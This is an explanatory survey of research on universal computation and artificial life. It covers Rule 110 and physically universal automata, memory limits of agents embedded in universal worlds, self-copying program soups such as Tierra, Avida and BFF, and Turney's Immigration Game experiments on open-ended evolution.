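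Cook's version ran exponentially slower than the Turing machine it simulated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial one, so the simulation takes at most a fixed power of the machine's running time. Cotler and colleagues then worked out the encoder and decoder in full and showed that these also take only polynomial time, which makes Rule 110 locally universal by their definition. It is unknown whether Rule 110 is globally universal or whether it contains universal self-reproducers. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it does contain self-reproducers of this kind and suspect that extending the existing construction might produce one.

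A machine can reproduce in a single row of cells. Cotler and colleagues modified von Neumann's machine so that each copy appears level with its parent, which keeps reproduction inside a strip 2,000 cells high. They then treated each column of the strip as one cell. This makes the self-reproducer one-dimensional, but each cell has 29<sup>2000</sup> possible states, compared with two in Rule 110.

### Changing any part of the world

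Even a globally universal automaton may severely limit what a machine can do to its surroundings. *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (Janzing, 2010) proposed the standard of physical universality, which requires complete control over any finite region. Janzing wanted a model of control in which the controller is made of the same stuff as the thing it controls, so that any part of the world can play either role. Life, for instance, is not physically universal, because nothing in it can build an orphan.

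The requirement is demanding because one arrangement of the surroundings must work for every possible content of the region. *A Physically Universal Turing Machine* (Salo and Törmä, 2020) gives an example from Newtonian physics. A cube of space contains some balls, and you may place moving objects outside it. Exactly three minutes later, the cube must be empty if the number of balls was even, or hold the same number in roughly the same positions if it was odd. You have to choose the objects without knowing how many balls there are.

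Life would fail this kind of test even if it had no orphans. A lone live cell deep inside a region dies at the first step, so no machine outside could distinguish that region from an empty one. A physically universal automaton must therefore be reversible, as Schaeffer (2014) explains in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. Since no reversible automaton is globally universal, no automaton can be both physically and globally universal.

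Reversibility is not enough either. Norman Margolus's billiard-ball automaton is reversible and can compute, but it allows walls that nothing can cross, move or destroy. A machine outside a box made of these walls could not find out what was inside.

Janzing left open whether any automaton was physically universal, and Schaeffer constructed the first. Its grid is divided into two-by-two blocks of cells, and each cell is either empty or holds a particle. At each step, opposite corners of every block swap contents, unless the block holds exactly three particles. The division into blocks then shifts by one cell diagonally. A lone particle therefore travels along a diagonal forever, and particles affect each other only when exactly three share a block.

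If nothing interferes, all the particles in a square region of this world eventually leave it in four groups that move along the diagonals. To transform the region, Schaeffer places other particles outside it to intercept these groups and line up the information they carry. Further collisions act as logic gates, forming a circuit that reconstructs the region's original contents, applies the desired transformation, and calculates which particles to send back to form the result. This method can rotate any five-by-five pattern by 90 degrees or multiply two numbers written in the cells.

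Aaronson, in a blog post with the same title as Schaeffer's paper, explains the value of physical universality by imagining a world of "ivory-tower, eggheaded nerds". They can search for counterexamples to a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but they can't build a shelter against a hail of stray 1s or even find out whether it is hailing. Physical universality is meant to rule out such a world, which computational universality allows.

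But physical universality doesn't imply ordinary Turing-completeness. In Schaeffer's automaton, any finite collection of particles in an otherwise empty grid soon disperses, and the particles never interact again. Such a collection can carry out any fixed circuit of logic gates, but it can't keep computing indefinitely, as a Turing machine may need to. Schaeffer adds that being able to construct any pattern doesn't by itself imply that self-reproducing machines exist.

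Researchers have since found other physically universal systems. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) describes one on a single row, where particles move one or two cells per step in either direction. Their 2020 paper describes a Turing machine with five states and a two-dimensional tape that is physically universal under a definition adapted to Turing machines.

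### The price of control

Janzing proved that in a physically universal automaton, no finite device can guarantee that a region stays in a chosen state forever regardless of what the cells outside contain. Such a device would stop anything far away from ever altering the region, but physical universality guarantees that some arrangement of the outside cells will replace both the region and the device with the contents of a distant part of the grid.

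A less controllable world can protect a structure better. *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (Janzing and Wocjan, 2018) describes adding indestructible bricks to Life. A wall of bricks around a row of three live cells would let the row flip back and forth forever, whatever happened outside. A finite amount of building would produce endless repetitions, but no machine could ever remove the wall.

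In Schaeffer's automaton, you can switch one cell on and off *n* times by aiming a stream of *n* spaced particles at it and keeping the surrounding space clear. Janzing and Wocjan proved that any device for repeating an operation *n* times in this automaton must be at least *n* cells across. The particles of a smaller device would disperse before it finished. Whether device size must grow similarly in every physically universal automaton is an open question.

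The definition also leaves it to someone outside the world to choose the right arrangement. In Schaeffer's proof, a mathematician designs a separate machine for each transformation and places every particle exactly. Aaronson thought a single programmable machine should be possible, but described the existing construction as "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise".

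## An agent simulated inside a universal world: the limit set by its memory

The designers of machines in Life and in Schaeffer's automaton can use as much of the grid as they need, but an agent living there would start with only the cells it was made of. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent whose memory is a fixed set of cells. The big world hypothesis is the idea that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on one final solution. Researchers usually model this by artificially capping the agent's memory or computing time, but Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limit to follow from the agent being part of the world.

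### A fixed memory in an unbounded world

The worlds in question are Turing-complete and follow the same local rule everywhere, as Conway's Game of Life does. The agent is a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of possible internal states, and it runs under that same rule. Some cells hold the agent's internal state, and others hold its input and output. At each of the agent's steps, the input and the internal state determine the output and the next internal state.

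Suppose the agent has three bits of memory and no input. It has only 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 states, so it must return to an earlier one within eight steps and then loop, as a laptop without outside input eventually would. It can ring a bell every eighth step but not every ninth, although the world around it could run a program that rings one every ninth step.

An agent that receives input need not repeat itself, since it can copy an irregular input. But a three-bit agent can distinguish only eight pasts. Suppose it reads a series of opening and closing brackets and must report when every bracket is closed. It has to remember how many are open. There are nine possible counts from zero to eight, but the agent has only eight states, so it will confuse two of the counts and sometimes give the wrong answer. A Turing machine can do this task by keeping the count on its tape.

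Lewandowski and colleagues prove that for any agent of this kind, some sequences of inputs and outputs are impossible. Their proof uses the number of memory cells as the limit. The correct limit is the number of states those cells can be in, which is 2<sup>*m*</sup> for *m* two-valued cells, but the conclusion still holds. They also note that an agent has a minimum size, so it can't sense or change arbitrarily small details, and that the world may need many steps to run one step of the agent.

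### AIXI, an agent without a memory limit

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is not limited by memory. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), it considers roughly every environment that a program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. It adjusts the weights as observations come in, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments.

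No program can implement AIXI. Orseau and Ring (2012) say in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a real machine built to this design would compute forever and never act. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can even make a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's choice. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and refining the estimates of both may never show whether they are equal. If an action slightly worse than the best is acceptable, and future reward is suitably defined, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on such an action, though nobody can tell in general when they have settled.

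AIXI is also not part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not run by the game. This causes a problem when the world contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments that programs can describe, which excludes any environment containing AIXI.

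A variant called reflective AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it but call its need for unlimited computing power a serious limitation. None of these ideal agents shows what an agent could do with the resources of the world that runs it.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure called interactivity for how well an agent keeps adapting. It compares the agent's behaviour over the next *T* steps with its behaviour so far, where "behaviour" means the record of both inputs and outputs:

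I<sub>*T*</sub> = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the algorithmic complexity of the future behaviour, and K(future | past) is its complexity when the program is also given the past behaviour. An agent that always outputs 0 scores close to zero because its future is simple. An agent that outputs coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

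Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, though they call this thesis speculative. However, an agent can have high interactivity without ever learning anything. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 random binary digits and outputs them in a loop. After one full loop, its interactivity over the next 1,000 steps is about 1,000, because a program that reproduces those steps would have to contain all the digits, but given the past, it only has to copy them.

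Their first theorem is that the highest interactivity an agent can achieve has upper and lower limits that both rise with its memory. More memory helps because a larger agent can store a longer string, as the looping agent shows. The upper limit holds because a program can reproduce the agent's behaviour by simulating the agent, so the behaviour can't be much more complex than the agent.

This argument works if the agent's only input is its own output. The proof does not cover input from outside, which adds information to the record that the agent didn't produce. For example, a world could feed a three-bit agent the same million random digits over and over, and the agent's interactivity over the next million steps would be about a million.

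The second theorem is about a practical version of the measure, which is needed because no program can compute algorithmic complexity in general. The agent includes a predictor of its own future behaviour. Its score is the prediction error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. The theorem is that an agent maximising this score is limited by its finite capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

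The need to keep learning is largely built into the score. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero by definition. If the part that chooses actions stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn the resulting pattern, and the difference between the copies disappears.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the practical version on neural networks in a task with no outside world. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and at each step a network received its previous action and produced the next. A simple linear predictor forecast the actions. The training procedure simulated ten steps ahead and adjusted the network to increase the gap between the errors of a frozen version of the predictor and a version that kept learning.

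The experiment compared a deep ReLU network, which replaces negative values with zero between its layers, with a deep linear network, which omits this step, so all its layers together amount to a single linear transformation. The deep linear network sustained its interactivity, producing actions that rose and fell in a slowly changing wave. Adding layers raised its score considerably, and widening them raised it slightly. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern.

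A wide enough ReLU network can represent everything a deep linear network can, so the failure probably came from training. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten simulated steps was like training a network with up to 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues think the resulting instability may partly explain the difference. In the experiment, one training method worked better with one kind of network on an artificial task. The experiment did not test whether high interactivity helps an agent do anything else, and the networks were not running inside a universal world like Life.

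### Growing and writing things down

The three-bit agent has to repeat itself because its memory never grows. An agent that can grow, or write on its surroundings and read the marks later, can use more memory than it started with. Turing's machine does this with its tape, which *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* points out is its only unlimited part. Rogozhin's universal machine has four states, so an agent with three bits of internal memory and an endless tape can be a universal computer.

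This doesn't contradict the proof about fixed memory. If the tape counts as part of the agent, the agent's memory is not fixed, so the proof doesn't apply. If the tape counts as part of the world, the agent is still a finite automaton, but it reads its own notes as input.

In Orseau and Ring's model, the world computes the agent, and the agent can grow. They limit only the length of its initial program, and afterwards the world's rule determines its size. One of their examples is a square of Life cells containing a "heart", a pattern that the agent must preserve while gliders may arrive from outside. Once the agent and its surroundings interact, the boundary between them may blur or disappear.

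Life limits how fast such an agent can grow. Effects spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so a pattern *n* cells wide can affect at most (*n* + 2*t*)<sup>2</sup> cells after *t* steps. For a pattern ten cells wide, that is 44,100 cells after 100 steps and about four trillion after a million. The agent's resources are finite at every moment but have no fixed upper limit. A program that needs a trillion cells of memory must wait at least about half a million steps for them, and information stored far away takes many steps to retrieve.

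The same formula gives the number of cells that can affect the agent. Over five steps, any cell in a 20-by-20 square can affect a ten-cell-wide agent. The square has 400 cells and the agent has only 100, so the agent can't store the state of everything that might soon affect it unless its surroundings are regular enough to have a shorter description. A larger agent has the same problem if it looks further ahead.

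*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) tests whether marks in the surroundings can replace internal memory. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. For instance, a folded page corner shows a reader that the page was once flat. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped from the history without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

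In the experiments, simulated agents learned by trial and error to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, seeing only the area around them. The simplest agents had between 16 and 576 adjustable numbers for each action. When the shortest path was visible, a simple agent with 16 numbers per action earned more reward than one with 64 that saw no path. Without a visible path, no simple agent with fewer than 256 numbers per action could reach the goal.

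The experimenters had drawn that path, so it gave the agent information it had never gathered. They also ran a version in which the agent left a gradually fading trail as it moved, which is a better test of external memory. The trail increased reward for agents of nearly every size. But the evidence that it could make up for a smaller internal memory was statistically significant only for agents with 256 numbers per action.

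An agent that can write things down is no longer limited to a fixed amount of memory, but it still needs somewhere to write, marks that last, and a way to find and use them. A universal world doesn't guarantee any of these to a particular agent. In Life, a stray glider could destroy the agent's notes, and ash could fill the space it needs for more. Even with a perfect endless tape, an agent could not solve the halting problem.

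### Does pursuing any goal require a universal computer?

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) argues that an autonomous agent pursuing arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal state depends on more than its current input, its internal logic generates some of its actions, and it can read from and write to its environment. The proof matches each state of a universal Turing machine to an internal state of the agent and uses the environment as the tape. The agent's goal is to reach the state in which the machine accepts its input.

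An agent that could achieve every computational goal would have to be Turing-complete, because running any given program is one such goal. The proof does not show that autonomy itself requires Turing-completeness. Azadi writes down the rules an agent would need to imitate a Turing machine, but does not prove that every autonomous agent has them. A heating controller with a timer meets all three conditions without being a universal computer.

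Another step in the proof relies on the false claim that a program can answer every question about the behaviour of any machine weaker than a Turing machine. For machines whose tape is only as long as their input, no program can decide in every case whether the machine accepts at least one input.

Even if the theorem were sound, it would show that an agent must be Turing-complete to pursue arbitrary goals, not that being Turing-complete is enough. If "arbitrary goals" includes every possible state of the world, even a Turing-complete agent in Life doesn't qualify, because no agent there can build an orphan, a pattern that no earlier state can produce. Azadi's construction also assumes an endless environment that keeps whatever the agent writes.

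Prediction is a clear example of a goal that universality does not guarantee. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of binary digits and predict the next one, with unlimited time, memory and data. For any such predictor, a second program can run it and output the opposite of each digit it predicts. The predictor is then wrong every time, even though the sequence is computable. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a universal world with enough memory could run both.

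Legg also proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of algorithmic complexity up to *n* must have complexity of roughly *n* or more. Some long programs can learn all these sequences, but a much shorter program can't, no matter how much tape it has or how much of each sequence it reads.

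## Programs that copy themselves: Tierra, Avida and random program soups

Evolution can produce new programs without anyone writing them, so it can be used to test whether complexity keeps growing in a universal system left to itself. The ecologist Tom Ray made an early attempt with Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that because instruction sets like Tierra's are capable of universal computation, evolving programs "should be able to generate any level of complexity".

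### Tierra and its parasites

Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Ray put a single hand-written program of 80 instructions into it. This program, the ancestor, only copies itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy, which gets its own simulated processor. The programs take turns running. Once the soup is about 80% full, the system deletes programs to make room, starting with those that are old or have made many errors. Mutations come from copying errors and from random changes to the soup.

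The programs compete for processor time and memory, and no rule rewards any other behaviour. They can't overwrite each other, but they can run each other's code, which made parasites possible. One parasite arose when a single-bit change in the ancestor made the marker in front of the copying routine look like the end marker. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only that much of itself. The offspring had no copying routine, but it could run the routine of any full-length program nearby. In runs that favoured short programs, these parasites outcompeted their hosts until the hosts became scarce. The parasites then died off and the hosts recovered.

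The programs evolved several relationships that Ray had not designed. Programs with 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around it. When a parasite ran the copying routine of a "hyper-parasite", the parasite's own processor ended up making copies of the hyper-parasite. After hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheaters with 27 instructions then appeared, which settled between these programs and took control of their processors.

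### Longer programs, but not more complex ones

Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, roughly meaning that it keeps producing new or more complex forms without levelling off. Standish wrote in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that researchers had long recognised that neither Tierra nor Avida, a similar system, did this. Both produced a rich variety of programs at first and then stopped producing new ones.

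Standish measured whether Tierra's programs became more complex. Length is a poor guide, because a program can fill up with junk that has no effect. Algorithmic complexity has a similar problem, since random junk has no short description. Standish therefore counted how many programs of the same length behave in the same way. Tierra has 32 kinds of instruction, so if *N* programs of length *L* behave identically, the complexity of each one, measured in instructions, is:

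C = *L* − log<sub>32</sub> *N*

For example, if 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything at all, it has 32<sup>20</sup> equivalents and a complexity of 60.

Standish ran the programs against each other in pairs and compared the results to decide which ones behaved identically. This gave 26 distinct types. Counting every equivalent program was impossible, so Standish estimated the number from samples of each type's close mutants. Even the sampling took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines.

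The run lasted six billion instructions. Program length grew from 80 to 526 instructions within the first 1.4 billion executed, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70, the highest of all 26 types, while a 397-instruction program that appeared late in the run had a complexity of about 34. This was only one run, and not an especially long one.

Standish's *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* describes a further experiment, which varied how much processor time longer programs received. If every program gets the same amount, short programs win and the ancestor's descendants get shorter. If the amount is proportional to length, programs grow until one takes up more than half the memory and has no room to copy itself. A setting between these extremes produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor, but complexity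 did not keep rising.

Standish's explanation is that programs quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. Programs in Tierra have little to adapt to besides uniform memory, regular turns on the processor and each other. Ray had hoped that the other programs would be enough, because each new way of exploiting a neighbour favours programs that evolve a defence.

Standish also proposed a mathematical limit on complexity in Tierra, but it is too high to explain the results. Tierra's "random" numbers come from a short deterministic formula, so the starting state determines everything in a run, and a deterministic process can add almost no algorithmic complexity to its starting state. But that state includes the Tierra simulator itself, which is far longer than the 400 binary digits of the ancestor. Replacing the formula with physical randomness from the computer's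 hardware made no clear difference.

### Avida's tasks and languages

According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Each program has its own cell in a grid and can earn extra processor time by performing calculations on numbers that the system supplies. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) used a version with nine logic tasks. The easiest doubled a program's share of processor time, and the hardest multiplied it by 32. Standish notes that complexity increases in Avida with tasks like these. But people have to supply the tasks, and a program that can do all nine has no more rewards to gain.

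Turing-complete languages also differ in how well programs written in them can evolve. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, tested a version of redcode, an earlier language whose instructions come with separate numbers that specify where to act. A random change to an instruction or its numbers rarely leaves a combination that makes sense. More than 99.7% of mutations to code that the programs ran were harmful. In 100 trials of at least 2,000 generations each, no helpful mutation appeared after generation 70. Tierra and Avida avoid this problem by having instructions search for markers instead of using numbers.

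Evolution can also get stuck even in a language that suits it. Avida's ancestor program measured its length by finding its end, but many of its descendants evolved a faster method. They measured the distance to the copying loop in the middle and doubled it. This works only while the loop stays exactly halfway, so a mutation that lengthens the program usually ruins its copies. After 20,000 units of simulated time, programs in 72.5% of trials with the standard language had settled on an inflexible method of this kind, which made it hard for them to grow and acquire new abilities.

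### Copying from a random start

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written copier. To find out how rare copiers are, C G and colleagues tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible Avida programs with eight instructions. They found 914 that could reproduce, or about one in 230 million, and no shorter program could. Avida makes reproduction relatively easy because it has ready-made instructions for reserving memory, copying an instruction and splitting off the offspring. The 914 copiers belonged to two families, and in later experiments only one family evolved the ability to do any of the logic tasks.

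Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random programs and no built-in reproduction. Their main system, BFF, is based on Brainfuck, a minimal Turing-complete programming language. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or mark the start and end of a loop. Nearly all the other values do nothing.

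The soup contains 131,072 of these programs, all random at first. The system repeatedly picks two, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single 128-byte program for a limited time, and splits it back into two. Because the instructions act on the same string that holds the code, a program can rewrite itself and its partner. The system has no built-in goal or reward.

Even so, copiers appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of the 1,000 runs by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. A typical copier uses a loop to copy itself over its partner one byte at a time. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the contents of the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses much more than a random one.

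The researchers then tested where the copiers came from. If copiers were usually present by chance at the start, takeovers should happen early, but only three of 1,000 runs had one within 128 rounds. When the researchers added one hand-written copier at the start, 22% of runs had a takeover that early. About half the runs without mutation still ended in a takeover, so mutation was not necessary. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

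### A language in which copiers did not appear

Copiers did not arise in every language the researchers tried. SUBLEQ is a Turing-complete language with one instruction. The instruction reads three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and subtracts the value at position *b* from the value at position *a*. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to position *c*. Otherwise it continues with the next three numbers.

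Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote a copier in SUBLEQ, but their shortest took up 60 of the 64 available bytes. They suspected this was too long to arise by chance, so they designed a variant called RSUBLEQ4. Its instruction reads four numbers, so it can store the result of the subtraction in a third place, and it counts positions from the current instruction instead of from the start of the program. These changes shortened the copier to 25 bytes.

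When the researchers put one hand-written copier into a soup of either language, copiers often took over quickly. Soups that started with only random programs produced no copiers and were still almost completely random after billions of program runs. SUBLEQ's rules do allow copying, unlike those of the automaton of Cotler and colleagues, which make reproduction impossible.

Chance alone was unlikely to produce a copier, since a random 25-byte string has roughly one chance in 2<sup>200</sup> of matching the hand-written one. Many other strings might also work, and a shorter copier may exist, so the true odds are better, but billions of attempts cover very little of that space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself to the neighbouring program. Nearly all of those soups had a takeover within 1,000 rounds. They think the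 length of the shortest copier is critical but probably not the only factor.

### The cost of finding a copier

In 2024 the researchers could detect a copier only after it had spread through the soup, so they couldn't easily tell whether interaction between programs helped to create copiers or only helped them multiply. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues answered this in *BFF* with a test for individual programs. The test pairs a program with random partners for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks whether most of the bytes come out the same.

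They used it to count how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first copier. Each interaction in the soup counted as two tests because it can change both programs. For comparison, they generated random programs that never interacted, choosing the bytes in four different ways.

| Where the programs came from | Programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
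| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with the mix of bytes that a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, half instructions and half other values | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction half | 94,000 |

The language and program length were the same for every method, so the system could express the same programs each time. But the worst method needed about 300 times as many tests as the best.

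Much of the difference comes from how few byte values are instructions. With ten out of 256, a uniformly random program contains two or three instructions on average, compared with about 32 if half its bytes are instructions. The value 64 helps because it makes the two pointers more likely to start 64 bytes apart, at matching places in the two programs, so that a simple loop can make an exact copy.

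Uniform random sampling needed about six times as many tests as interaction did. The gap was larger when Knierim and colleagues mutated existing programs instead of generating new ones. Changing one byte in a hundred at each step, close to the rate in the soup, took 440 million tests with uniformly random bytes. With the best mix of bytes, it took just under a million, again fewer than the soup needed. The researchers concluded that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search for copiers.

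They also tested whether copiers have to be assembled from pieces that earlier copying has put together. They cancelled any interaction that joined too many pieces or built on too many earlier joins. Copiers still appeared, with only a modest delay even under strict limits, but they could no longer take over the soup. Copiers therefore needed interaction to spread, since a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto, but they could arise without it.

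The fastest searches depended on outside help, because people who knew which bytes were instructions, and why 64 was useful, chose the mix of bytes. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, had seen a similar effect in Avida. Among a billion random 15-instruction programs, they found 58 that could copy themselves. They then generated another billion, using each instruction as often as it occurred in those 58, and found 14,495, about 250 times as many. A mix that leaves out the instruction that splits off the offspring makes the search hopeless, because no Avida program can reproduce without it.

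### Giving the soup problems to solve

A program that takes over a soup by copying itself might do nothing else. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added mathematical tasks to a soup of about 524,000 random programs, each with 32 bytes of code for the Z80, a real processor. They divided the soup into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate, which is difficult on a Z80 because it has no multiplication instruction. A correct answer raised a program's chance of being chosen to interact from 30% to 100%, but the program still had to copy itself.

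Programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve tasks, but the first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory at once, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for calculation. When Cicala and colleagues removed that instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time, but it took much longer to spread. When there were also no tasks to reward compact copiers, the looping programs had not fully replaced the 32-byte copiers after ten million rounds.

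Success also depended on how the tasks were arranged. Populations that worked on a single hard polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Populations reliably solved hard polynomials only when different groups worked on different tasks and 5% of interactions drew a partner from the whole soup. Programs that could solve an easy polynomial then sometimes reached a group with a harder one, where evolution could build on them.

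## Immigration Games: does unlimited evolution need Turing-complete rules?

Tierra, Avida and BFF all use Turing-complete languages, so they can't show whether evolution needs such a language to keep producing new things. In *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games*, Turney (2020) investigated this by running one evolutionary model under 39 cellular-automaton rules, 13 of them known to be Turing-complete.

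### Life for two players

Don Woods invented the Immigration Game in 1971 as a two-player version of Conway's Game of Life. Live cells are red or blue, and each player chooses a starting pattern in one colour. Cells live and die as in Life. A live cell keeps its colour until it dies, and a new cell takes the majority colour of its three live neighbours. In Turney's version, a colour's score is the number of live cells it has gained by the end of the game, or zero if it has lost cells.

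Turney's program, Model-T, keeps a population of 100 starting patterns and plays them against each other. For each birth, it picks a parent with a good record, copies it with changes, and discards the pattern with the worst record. The program can flip cells, add or remove a row or column, mix two patterns, or join two patterns side by side. A generation is 100 births, and each run lasted 50 generations.

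A Python program outside the grid does all the copying and selection, and the cellular automaton is used only to run the games. Turney (2019) explains in *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life* that Life's self-copying patterns are much too slow for an experiment like this. Model-T therefore tests how a rule affects contests between patterns, not whether patterns could evolve unaided under that rule.

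### Thirty-nine rules

Life's rule specifies how many live neighbours cause a birth and how many let a live cell survive. Changing those numbers gives 262,144 rules. Turney used only the 8,192 in which births require an odd number of live neighbours, so that one colour always has a majority, and took three groups of 13 from them. The first contained all those then known to be Turing-complete, including Life. The second was a random sample of the 8,192. The third was a random sample of rules in which three live neighbours cause a birth but one does not, because such rules let patterns both grow and shrink.

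Turney judged whether evolution was continuing by measuring how often the better half of the population beat random patterns of the same size and density. Evolution counted as "open" if this win rate rose steadily throughout the run, "closed" if it rose and then levelled off, and "none" if it stayed at 50%.

| Group of rules | Open | Closed | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be Turing-complete | 13 | 0 | 0 |
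| Random sample | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Random sample, births with three neighbours but not one | 9 | 2 | 2 |

A much quicker test predicted these results. For each rule, Turney ran 1,000 random 16-by-16 patterns for 200 steps and counted how many ended with at least a quarter more live cells than they started with. Some patterns grew this much under each of the 29 open rules, but none did under the other ten. Turney concluded that Turing-completeness is sufficient but not necessary for open-ended evolution in this model, while the ability to grow is both sufficient and necessary.

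The evidence that Turing-completeness is unnecessary is incomplete. At least one of the 16 open rules outside the first group would have to be Turing-incomplete, and Turney does not prove this for any of them. The best candidates are five rules under which a single live neighbour causes a birth, so that every pattern expands forever. Two of these reached final win rates of 76.0% and 70.8%, but the other three reached only 50.2%, 51.0% and 52.0%, which is weaker evidence that they are open. Turney classed these three as open because their patterns were visibly competing and seemed likely to improve in longer runs. If they don't count as open, growth no longer predicts the results perfectly.

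Growth also matters partly because of how the games are scored. If both patterns shrink, they tie at zero, so selection can't favor either one. Turney expected growth to be necessary for this reason but was surprised that nothing else seemed to be.

Turney's 2019 study, which used a similar model with Life's rule, shows that a Turing-complete rule is not enough by itself. When every pattern had to stay at five by five cells, the win rate stopped rising after about 30 generations. There are only 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, patterns of that size, so improvement had to end eventually, but it ended after only about 6,000 births. Patterns that could change size continued to improve.

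### What a win rate can show

A win rate can't exceed 100%, and the three closed rules all ended above 99%. Their populations may have stopped improving, or they may have kept improving in ways that random opponents were too weak to reveal. A rate still rising after 50 generations may also level off later. Turney acknowledged that the runs, which could take two weeks each, might have been too short, and suggested using harder opponents as the population improves.

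The 2019 study also tried a measure with no fixed maximum, which compares the best patterns of generation *n* with the best of every earlier generation:

f<sub>*n*</sub> = sum of (2*p* − 1) over all earlier generations

Here *p* is the chance that the current patterns beat those of a given earlier generation. A guaranteed win adds 1 to the score, an even chance adds 0, and a guaranteed loss subtracts 1. If a population stops improving, its score stays level. When patterns could merge, the score was still rising after 100 generations.

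This is better evidence of continuing improvement, but the later patterns were also larger, and this measure doesn't match opponents by size. A pattern can also get better at winning without becoming more complex. Evolution also hadn't come close to the best patterns that Life allows. Enthusiasts have designed patterns called breeders to fill space as quickly as possible, and all five breeders that Turney tested beat the evolved patterns.

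Each game also runs on a finite grid with a time limit, although both increase with the size of the patterns, so no single game has the unlimited memory and time that Turing-completeness assumes.

### Why decidable behaviour limits complexity

Researchers disagree about what open-ended evolution means. Some require only a continual supply of new forms, while others require complexity that can grow without limit (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*). *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) uses the second definition. It covers only computable systems that never repeat a state. In a computable system, a program can work out the state at any step from the starting state.

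Hernández-Orozco and colleagues define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps reaching new highs and any later falls are small by comparison. In effect, complexity must eventually stay above any level you name. They use this definition because a simpler one, requiring only that every state is followed at some point by a more complex one, is too easy to meet. If complexity means algorithmic complexity, a program that just counts upwards meets it, because it keeps reaching numbers with no short description.

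They also need a measure that doesn't count random strings as complex. One such measure, sophistication, splits a nearly shortest description of a string into a program that captures the string's structure and data that supplies the rest. The program must finish on every input. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that can be used in such a split. A million repetitions of "01" have low sophistication because the program is short. A million coin tosses do too, because the program only has to copy out the data. A record of many games played with random moves under a long, arbitrary rule book would have high sophistication, because the program would have to contain the rule book.

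The physicist Charles Bennett proposed another measure, logical depth, which is the time a nearly shortest program takes to produce the string. Repetitive and random strings are both shallow, while the result of a long calculation with no shortcut is deep.

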